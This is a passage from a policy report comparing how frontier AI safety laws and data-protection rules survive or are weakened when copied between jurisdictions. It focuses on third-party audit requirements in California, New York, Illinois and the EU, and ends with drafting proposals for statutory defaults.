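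The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an audit requirement in July 2025. Its analysis, *SB 53* (2025), argued that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves honestly without outside checks, any more than a teacher would let students grade their own exams. The audits would have begun in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. CSIS reports that the final text dropped the requirement and only requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators.

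New York's RAISE bill also began with an audit requirement, which CSIS says met fierce opposition. The signed law has California's disclosure rule instead, and it is not entirely clear who removed the audit requirement. The California committee described audits as part of the bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025, which would mean the requirement was dropped in later negotiations with the governor. But the Future of Privacy Forum does not mention audits in its account of what those negotiations changed.

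Illinois then enacted an audit duty in 2026. An earlier bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, had proposed a yearly audit of each developer's compliance with its own safety protocol. The wording of the final law, however, suggests that Illinois copied its audit from SB 1047, which never became law. Both texts require an assessment of the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel", and the lead auditor's signature. Both also require the developer to keep the full report for as long as the model is available plus five years.

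| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53, as amended in July 2025 | Illinois SB 315 (enacted in 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2026 | 2030 | 2028 |
| What the auditor checks | The bill's safety duties, including a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | The developer's own protocol, and whether it is clear enough to judge | The developer's framework, public reports and related duties |
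| What the state receives | A redacted report, and the full one on request | A high-level summary | A redacted report |
| What the public receives | A redacted report | A summary in the attorney general's annual report | A summary and a redacted report |
| Control of auditors | State regulations and fines | Fines | Rules on independence and competence, but no fines |

Although the clauses are similar, Illinois's audit covers less than SB 1047's would have. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, so its auditor would have had to consider whether they did. Illinois copied the audit without this duty of care, into a law based on SB 53, which mostly requires developers to publish plans and follow them.

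### How the Illinois audit works

The statute, as published by the Illinois General Assembly, sets out the process in some detail.

1. The duty applies to large frontier developers, which Illinois defines as California does. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. Because the revenue test looks at the previous calendar year, a company that first passes $500 million in 2028 would qualify in January 2029 and come under the audit duty that April.
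2. The developer chooses and pays an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier AI safety, so an accounting firm could qualify by working with specialists.
3. The developer gives the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including full versions of documents it has published with redactions. It can make the auditor read them on its premises, and restrict copying and even note-taking.
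4. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and recommends improvements. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. If it receives the report on 1 October 2028, it has until 31 October. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

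The developer can redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the original and describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information. But the developer makes these decisions itself, and the act gives the state no power to compare the redacted version with the original.

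The most serious loss from SB 1047 is the attorney general's right to see the full report on request. SB 1047 kept that report out of public records, and Illinois also exempts any full report the state holds from public-records requests, although its act never entitles the state to one. The exemption may be left over from stronger wording. The Illinois attorney general could probably obtain the full report by suing a developer, but would first need enough evidence to bring a case, and that evidence may be in the redacted passages.

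The Illinois act improves on SB 1047 in other ways. Its rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed, and a developer that skips the audit faces the act's main penalty. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to order a missing audit, but developers would generally have faced civil penalties only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The audit covers the section on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements, but not the separate section on incident reporting, so an auditor would not necessarily check whether a developer had failed to report a critical safety incident. Yet under the act, a federal law can serve as a substitute only if it includes audits of incident reporting.

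The act also doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be. One auditor might spend a week reading policies, while another interviews engineers and checks the original test logs, and both could report substantial compliance. Readers will have to check the methods section to tell these reports apart. The act requires "generally accepted auditing standards", a familiar term in financial auditing, but standards for auditing frontier AI safety are still at an early stage.

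The duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the act takes effect. The first auditors may therefore check companies against frameworks that have been binding in Illinois for only a few months, though most of these companies will already have published a framework for California.

### Outside evaluation and inspection in the EU

The EU's AI Act lets developers do all their own testing, but the voluntary Code of Practice asks companies that sign it to have independent experts evaluate their most capable models. According to CSIS, a company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators.

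These evaluators test models, whereas the Illinois auditor checks compliance. CSIS discusses both as "third-party evaluations", which makes the European and American rules look more alike than they are. An evaluator under the Code could find the 20-point rise in the virus example even if the developer had followed its framework perfectly.

The Code's exceptions could excuse many companies. The first makes sense for a small update to a familiar model, but the company itself first judges whether the two models are similar, and an outsider might find a new ability that the company did not expect. The second suspends the commitment when there is a shortage of evaluators. Illinois law has no such exception, so a developer that cannot find an auditor breaks it.

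Companies objected that even this version of the commitment went beyond the AI Act. Their objection had some basis in the Act's text, but Yoshua Bengio, who had worked on the Code, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

The AI Office can check a developer without relying on the Code. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the office, demand documents and information from any developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge compliance, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It also allows these evaluations for investigating a systemic risk, especially after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The developer must provide access, which can include the source code.

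Article 93 then lets the Commission ask the developer to comply with the act, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it. It can fine a developer that refuses access or ignores such a request. In the virus example, the office could ask for the volunteers' results, have its own experts repeat the trial if the records looked incomplete, and then tell the developer to strengthen its safeguards.

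Outsiders may not know whether the AI Office has used these powers since August 2026, because the act does not require it to announce a request for documents. The powers also depend on staff who know what to ask for. The three articles do not mention searching a company's offices, so the AI Office relies on developers to hand over what it requests. KT's deletion of its server logs in South Korea shows how much an investigator can miss.

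The American state laws have no comparable inspection system. The attorneys general can sue and may use their general powers to investigate, but the Illinois act gives the state's emergency management agency no right to examine a model. South Korea's ministry has inspection powers but is mostly not using them yet.

### Voluntary audits

Six American companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois requires it. Their promise implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Meta agreed even though it refused to sign the EU's Code.

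The companies must hire these auditors one month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. Brundage and colleagues consider meaningful standards essential to an audit, since without them an auditor can do little more than compare a company with its own promises. The gap is short, and auditors need time to prepare anyway, but the value of the Accord's audits will depend heavily on those standards. A company that later ends its audits would break a political commitment rather than a law.

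A recent assessment of Anthropic is better evidence of what voluntary access can achieve. Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

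An outside organisation with good access therefore corrected a developer's account of a serious risk, although no law required the developer to cooperate. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers can see METR's conclusion but have to trust its judgement on the most important points. Anthropic's concern may well be sound, and publishing the evidence could then increase the risk that METR was measuring, which makes the problem harder to solve.

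A regulator could have received the full evidence in confidence. Illinois's act would not guarantee this even in 2028, because it entitles the state only to the redacted version of an audit.

California has meanwhile begun to develop an AI auditing profession without requiring anyone to use it. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework under which a state agency will oversee independent organisations that assess AI systems, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. These organisations will have to show expertise, credible methods and independence from the companies they assess. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

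California's auditor register may have little to do with frontier AI at first. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405*, the 2025 version of the bill applied only to audits that a state statute requires. If the enacted version kept that limit, it would not cover audits of safety frameworks, because SB 53 requires none. Illinois, by contrast, has a duty to hire auditors but no register or state regulations for them.

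### The case against compulsory audits

The best-supported objection to requiring outside audits is that there are too few qualified auditors. Commenters on a draft of the expert report behind SB 53 pointed to a young industry, a lack of agreed standards, and difficulty getting access to models. A rushed requirement could produce firms that fill in checklists and give the public false confidence. This objection is a version of Teubner's point that a rule may depend on conditions outside the law.

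The California committee replied that requiring audits from a future date helps to create the auditors, because nobody will train staff for a service that no one has to buy, and a date several years away gives firms time to prepare. This is plausible, but the committee thought the industry needed until 2030. Illinois allowed about eighteen months between the governor's signature and the start of the duty. That schedule is more realistic because the law covers few companies, but their auditors will need unusual expertise, and many of the people who have it have worked for those same companies.

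Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. A thorough audit costing $5 million would take 1% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million, but only 0.025% if it were $20 billion. Brundage and colleagues accept that more rigorous audits cost more, and that automation will not remove the whole cost. They also say that voluntary audits put careful companies at a disadvantage if their competitors skip them, which is an argument for requiring audits of everyone.

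At that price, however, a developer in Illinois could save money by skipping the audit and paying the maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. It would still face bad publicity and perhaps further penalties for failing to publish a report. The state can rely on the fine alone only if audits turn out to cost less than the fine.

The companies' concern about secrecy deserves more weight, because an auditor may see unreleased research, weaknesses in a company's security, or test results that would help someone make a weapon. A leak could do more damage than the violation the audit was meant to find. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information, under strict terms, with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired security testers. An AI company could show the most dangerous material to only a few members of the audit team, in a secure room.

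Illinois adopted this approach but allows restrictions on note-taking, which could weaken the audit. An auditor who cannot keep records will struggle to support a disputed finding later. Secrecy is also a much stronger reason to redact the public report than the state's copy, because officials can be legally required to protect what they read.

A more basic problem is that the developer selects the auditor. Illinois forbids tying an auditor's pay to the audit's result, but a developer can replace a strict auditor the following year, and the auditor knows this. Brundage and colleagues recommend rules against shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods before people move between audit firms and AI companies, and a body to supervise auditors. Illinois adopted none of these, nor SB 1047's fines for auditors who break the rules. Even a yearly audit by an excellent firm can go out of date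 quickly, since a developer may release several models before the next audit.

Not all companies oppose compulsory checks. When Newsom signed the two bills, OpenAI said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments, although it called California's laws a step in the right direction. A company facing several state laws may object less to audits than to a different audit in each state.

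### Illinois as a counterexample

The Illinois act shows that a frontier AI bill can become law with its audit requirement intact. It passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so the audit did not prevent broad support from both parties. The example is stronger because the text closely follows SB 1047, which California's governor had vetoed in full two years earlier.

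An audit requirement is still the exception in enacted state laws. Five of the six state bills that CSIS compared required an audit at some stage, and the sixth, in Massachusetts, required only disclosure. Three of the six have become law, but only Illinois's kept the audit requirement. Michigan's bill also includes an audit requirement but is far from passing, and CSIS expects that legislators may still remove or soften that requirement.

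Illinois kept only the audit, the least intrusive of the three checks. No state law in the comparison requires a frontier developer to let outsiders test its models, and the attorney general's right to read the full audit report disappeared with SB 1047. The Illinois audit is weaker than the one in that bill, despite stricter rules on conflicts of interest and a penalty for skipping it. It is still a meaningful check because the act specifies who must be audited, against what and by when, and an auditor can find a broken promise even without settled professional standards.

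Congress could still suspend the Illinois law before the first audit. The law's requirement that any federal substitute include audits would not prevent this, because it governs only which federal rules Illinois accepts voluntarily. If the law stays in force, the first reports could appear in 2028. A report of a serious deviation, followed by a correction or a lawsuit, would be much better evidence that the audit works than a series of reports that all find substantial compliance.

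## Why do some parts survive, and can a law be written to keep the rest?

No single factor explains which parts of a copied law survive. Duties that cost companies little and produce a published document tend to spread, but South Korea's privacy fines and Illinois's compulsory audit also survived, and both are expensive. Lawmakers can prevent some accidental losses by writing the start date, the regulator and the threshold into the statute itself. Careful drafting helps much less when a government wants the weaker version, as India's did when it removed the right to compensation.

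### Five explanations and nine cases

Each of these explanations gives a condition under which a part should survive, and implies that the copy will lose the part if that condition is missing.

- Low cost: companies have little reason to resist the duty. This fits Kahn-Freund's view that the power of organised groups limits what a country can borrow.
- Visible document: the duty produces a plan or report that a government can point to. The research on isomorphic mimicry suggests this one.
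- Existing institution: a court, ministry or regulator can do the work without waiting for a new body.
- Outside check: a foreign government or international body examines the part and rewards or penalises the country.
- Demand at home: courts, campaigners, legislators or angry voters press for it.

The table compares these explanations with nine outcomes in data protection and AI law. "Right" means that the explanation predicted what happened.

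| Case and outcome | Low cost | Visible document | Existing institution | Outside check | Demand at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent data regulator, South Korea: kept | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| Independent data regulator, India: weakened | Right | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Privacy fines, South Korea: strengthened | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Unclear | Right |
| Right to compensation, India: dropped | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
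| Employers' duties over hiring software, South Korea: dropped | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Safety frameworks, New York and Illinois: kept | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Whistleblower protection, New York: dropped | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Unclear |
| Outside audit, California and New York: dropped | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Outside audit, Illinois: enacted, but weaker than in SB 1047 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Unclear |
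| Correct predictions | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 7 |

The totals are only a rough guide. Many of the entries are matters of judgement, the cases are not a random sample, and a different selection could change the order.

The outside-check explanation has the best score, but five of its six correct predictions are losses in places where nobody was checking. Only South Korea's regulator survived under outside scrutiny. Without any adequacy decision, the Philippines created a regulator that confronted the government. Inspection is still weak in many countries after 25 years of aviation audits.

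Demand at home scores worst because experts and campaigners often lose, but it best explains how a copied law can become stronger than its source. South Korea's parliament raised the maximum privacy fine above the EU's after leaks that affected tens of millions of people, although the EU had not required it to.

### One country with a strong law and a weak one

South Korea has one of the world's toughest privacy regulators, but the maximum fine under its AI law is about $20,000. Its privacy and AI laws both burden companies there, so neither cost nor a national attitude to regulation can easily explain the difference.

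The two laws differ in who applies them. The privacy commission's main job is to protect personal data, while the science ministry also promotes the AI industry. The EU examined the commission before granting adequacy, but no foreign body examines the AI law. And when the ministry wrote the AI decree, there was no group of victims comparable to the customers of SK Telecom or Coupang. Two laws are too few to show which of these differences caused the narrowing, but the ministry's double role is the most likely reason because the ministry did the narrowing itself.

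The existing-institution explanation therefore needs to account for what else the institution does and which companies it already supervises. Schwab and colleagues identified 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, almost four in five of which existed before they took on that role. About half of the 144 have some enforcement power. Of the 31 created specifically for AI, only four do, and one of those is only proposed, in a Kenyan bill.

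Older regulators already have enforcement powers, but they use them on the companies they know. The survey found 55 recommendations from bodies that could enforce them, and 15 of these came from four documents on financial services. Banks take such advice seriously because they will deal with the same regulator again. But rules for single industries rarely reach AI developers. Of the 97 single-industry rules in the survey, only four dealt with evaluating a general-purpose model itself, and none of those was enforceable.

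### Why Illinois kept the audit

The Illinois audit is expensive and depends on scarce experts, and no foreign inspector checks it. Low cost is therefore a poor explanation for why the audit as a whole survived. Cost better explains why Illinois left out parts of SB 1047's version, such as the attorney general's right to the full report. The audit Illinois kept still produces a published report, which also fits the explanation that visible documents survive.

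Neither explanation shows why Illinois required an audit when California and New York had dropped theirs. Timing may have helped. By 2026 the largest developers already had to write safety frameworks for California, so an audit of those frameworks added less work than it would have in 2024. The near-unanimous votes show that legislators supported the bill, but not who pressed for the audit.

### A court that gave a borrowed rule more force

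Judges can strengthen a borrowed rule even when the legislature wants to limit it. *Driving Irritation* (Schuldt, 2023) traces how Thailand's Supreme Court did this with the English idea that a company can commit a crime.

English-style penalties for companies entered Siam (now Thailand) in the royal charters of the late nineteenth century. They covered specific failures, such as not keeping a record of shareholders, and required no proof of intent. In 1930 the Supreme Court went much further by convicting a company of defamation, which did require intent. The company's newspaper, the *Siam Free Press*, had truthfully reported that some people had confessed to misappropriating gold jewellery, but a true report could still be defamation under Siamese law. The court convicted the company as well as the editor, although a press law made only a company's manager or director liable.

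When Parliament adopted a new criminal code in 1956, it moved the company offences into a separate act and rejected a clause that would have applied all other offences to companies. In 1963 the Supreme Court overrode this choice in a case about a copied trademark. It held that the acts and intentions of a firm's representatives could count as the firm's own. English courts had taken similar steps in 1917 and 1944.

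Thai judges applied the rule more widely than English judges did, extending it to forgery, fraud, theft, trespass and manslaughter. The court did not explain why in its brief judgments. Schuldt infers the English influence from the timing and from decades of English legal training in Thailand. This inference is plausible but hard to prove. He also amends Teubner's theory of legal irritants, arguing that a foreign rule disturbs the law around it only if some institution chooses to use it.

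Thai law forbids punishment without a written offence, and scholars accuse the court of breaking that principle when it added this force. In 2015 the court convicted a company of stealing electricity although nobody had proved that any of its representatives did so. *The Supreme Court Jurisprudence on Corporate Criminal Liability 2010–2020* (Schuldt and Nidhi-u-tai, 2021) calls this area of law "doctrinally unfinished" after more than a century. In 2023 a government committee drafted a general rule for the criminal code, which would return the decision to parliament.

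South Korean judges could similarly restore the duties that the science ministry removed from employers, but only if somebody brings a suitable case. The main frontier AI safety laws mostly leave lawsuits to public authorities, so a court may never hear such a case if those authorities do nothing.

### When dropping a provision makes sense

This report has so far treated a lost provision as a failure. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, takes the opposite view. Its paper *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* describes the spread of EU digital rules as "regulatory imperialism" and urges poorer countries not to copy them wholesale.

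ITIF's best evidence is about government capacity. Kenya's data protection authority reported a 76% gap between its resources and what it needed. India's Board would have to oversee roughly 600 million entities with no state-level offices. In 2022 Cape Verde's regulator authorised more than 1,300 transfers of data abroad and fined nobody. Copying the EU's rules also does not reliably bring the promised reward, an EU adequacy decision. The EU supported Kenya's data protection bill and later praised the law as a model, but did not give the country one. Of the countries ITIF counts as part of the Global South, only Argentina and Uruguay had an adequacy decision when it wrote.

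The economic evidence is weaker. ITIF cites estimates that data restrictions cut output by 9.1% in South Africa and 7.8% in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. Copying the GDPR cannot explain those losses, because the GDPR took effect only in May 2018 and Indonesia passed its law in 2022. The GDPR also restricts transfers without requiring local storage, although ITIF blames it for local storage requirements. It generally doesn't require a regulator's permission for transfers under standard contracts, so Cape Verde could drop many of its permits and free staff for investigations without departing from the European model.

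Almada and Radu (2024) warn in *The Brussels Side-Effect* that even a faithful copy of the EU's AI Act may spread weak protection. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based most of the act on its power to regulate the single market. It adapted the method it uses for products such as machinery and toys. The provider of a high-risk system usually checks its own product against technical requirements, and private standards bodies supply much of the detail of those requirements.

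This method measures risk by multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity, which suits an exploding battery better than a gradual loss of equal treatment. Suppose hiring software lowers one group's chance of a job offer from 10% to 9% at many different employers. Each employer might find little wrong in its own assessment, but the group would lose about 1,000 offers over 100,000 applications. A country with its own constitution and full legislative powers does not need to inherit the EU's constraint. Brazil's AI bill, for instance, proposed individual rights beyond those in the EU's text.

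Almada and Radu are more persuasive about rights than about frontier safety, where many of the feared harms are deaths and physical damage. They also expected the act to spread widely, but other countries have so far copied few of its duties for general-purpose models. Still, their argument shows that a copied law can be poor even when its parts are "kept", since the word describes only how closely a copy follows its source.

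In extreme cases, a faithful copy does serious harm. Siems (2018), in *Malicious legal transplants*, gives the example of India's 1860 penal code, which brought a British ban on homosexual acts to a country that had not treated them as crimes. Other colonies adopted the ban, and many kept it after independence. Siems also warns against treating poor local fit as a defect, since some reformers borrow a law to change their society.

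### How to tell adaptation from loss

A practical test is to ask what the provision did in the source law and whether anything in the receiving country does the same. The change is an adaptation if another rule or body does it about as well, and a loss if nothing does, even if the government had a good reason for the change.

| Change | Job in the source law | Who does it in the receiving country | Result |
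|---|---|---|---|
| New York leaves out California's whistleblower section | Protects employees who report danger | General labour law protects many of them; nothing replaces the anonymous channel | Partly adaptation |
| South Korea exempts self-driving cars from some AI duties | Controls physical risks | The cars' own safety law | Adaptation, if that law is as strict |
| South Korea makes impact assessments voluntary | Makes public bodies and some companies consider people's rights | Another law will bind public bodies from February 2027; nothing similar binds private lenders | Adaptation for public bodies, loss for private lenders |
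| Vietnam has no training compute threshold | Singles out the most capable models | Rules on risky uses cover part of the job | Partly adaptation |
| India repeals the right to compensation | Pays victims | Nobody | Loss |

The replacement has to work in practice, so a ministry that could enforce a duty but never does doesn't count, though it may take a few years to judge. A poor country may also deliberately accept a loss because it cannot afford the institution. That can be reasonable, but calling it an adaptation would hide what citizens have given up.

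The test works only if the source law had a worthwhile purpose and achieved it. India's colonial ban had no worthwhile purpose, and if Almada and Radu are right, parts of the AI Act don't achieve theirs.

### Decide who owes what to whom

Park draws three lessons from South Korea for countries that want a lighter version of the EU's approach. The first is that even a short statute should keep developers, distributors and deployers legally separate. Each duty should go to whoever can prevent the problem at the lowest cost.

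The Korean guidelines show what happens when rules don't distinguish developers from deployers. Under them, developers should monitor systems in real time after selling them, and inform and train the companies that use them to provide services. A developer that lets anyone download its model may not know who those companies are. Vietnam's law defines developers, deployers and affected people separately, which shows that a country can borrow this distinction without copying the whole AI Act.

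Park's second lesson is to get flexibility from technical standards and keep the basic legal relationships clear. A standard can change as testing methods improve, while the statute still states who must test and whom the test should protect. His third lesson is to separate rules for AI systems from rules for the products and services that use them. A telephone company's duties to its subscribers are a poor model for hiring software, because the software puts the job applicant at risk rather than the customer.

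These lessons come from a critic who wants less general AI regulation, and no country has tested them together. Following them would make it harder for a ministry to reinterpret employers as "users", but wouldn't ensure that the ministry enforces the duties.

### Put defaults in the statute

Many hollow provisions depend on a decision that a government has not made. A legislature can write a default that applies until the government acts:

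"This Act applies from 1 January 2029. It covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless the government sets another figure. If the Safety Authority has no members on that date, the cybersecurity agency shall receive reports and exercise all the Authority's powers."

Fairly good evidence supports writing a fixed start date into the law. The GDPR took effect on the date in its text, while India's act left the date to the government, which took more than two years to announce it. A date is not enough if ministers can move it, as in Thailand, where the government twice postponed the law by decree. Only the legislature could change the date in Colorado's 2024 AI act, and it had to pass another bill to postpone the start from February to June 2026.

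Thresholds are harder to set in law because they go out of date, and a legislature may take years to replace a number. The sample clause lets the government change the number, but not add conditions the way South Korea's decree did. The decree also helps determine which military and security uses fall outside the act, as Schwab and colleagues point out, though parliament could have set those limits itself.

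A law that names a fallback regulator also needs to give it powers. Indonesia's fallback, the communications ministry, cannot impose the law's fines and was responsible for a data centre that criminals attacked. A better choice would be a body that already investigates companies and does not run the systems it supervises. Even then, a government might leave the temporary arrangement in place for years.

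Legislators could also use the four-part check that Schwab and colleagues applied to incident reporting duties. The researchers argue that a country can often repair a law by adding one missing element. Dubai's financial free zone did this in 2026, when a new framework supplied the certification system its 2023 data protection rules lacked. Those rules had made certification one of the conditions for some commercial uses of AI.

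A country that cannot penalise a foreign developer could collect reports in the same categories as the EU's Code and share them with the AI Office. The office could then demand information or restrict a model in Europe. This proposal has not been tried, and Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that the partner with more resources would tend to set the agenda. A restriction in Europe also might not protect users elsewhere.

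### Standards, market access and peer audits

International standards could save small countries from writing their own technical rules. They work best for questions such as how to run a test or format an incident report. Almada and Radu object that private standards bodies discuss political choices in technical language and seldom open their meetings to the public. Standards can also arrive late, and the EU's standards for general-purpose models are still missing. A law should therefore name a method that applies until the standards arrive.

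Foreign governments can also reward a country for keeping the difficult parts of a law it copies. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) lists four ways in which EU rules reach other countries' laws. Legislators may admire the EU rules, the EU may promote them in international bodies, companies that already comply may want the same rules at home, or the EU may attach conditions to trade. Only trade conditions give the EU direct leverage over what the copied law contains.

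Adequacy decisions are the best evidence for such conditions. South Korea strengthened its regulator while seeking one, and a study that ITIF cites found that digital trade rose by up to 14% in countries that obtained one. But whoever sets the conditions may protect their own citizens first. The EU's decision on Japan required extra rules for personal data transferred from Europe but left data collected in Japan under the ordinary law.

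No government offers a similar reward for frontier AI rules. Public purchasing could provide one on a smaller scale if several countries asked AI suppliers for the same test evidence. It would influence developers that want government contracts more than those that sell mainly to consumers.

Peer audits, in which countries inspect one another's systems, can reveal a gap that wouldn't show up in a list of statutes. The money-laundering evaluations do this by rating laws and results separately. Peer audits can also lead to new laws. In January 2021, about four years after evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating on company ownership, Congress required most companies to report their real owners, partly to meet the international standard. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from the requirement.

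Inspectors in an AI version would have to ask for laws and also for case files, such as an incident report and a record of what the authority did with it, because a government can produce a written procedure much more easily than a history of using it. The inspectors would also need an agreed standard, and countries do not yet have one for testing frontier models or reporting their failures.
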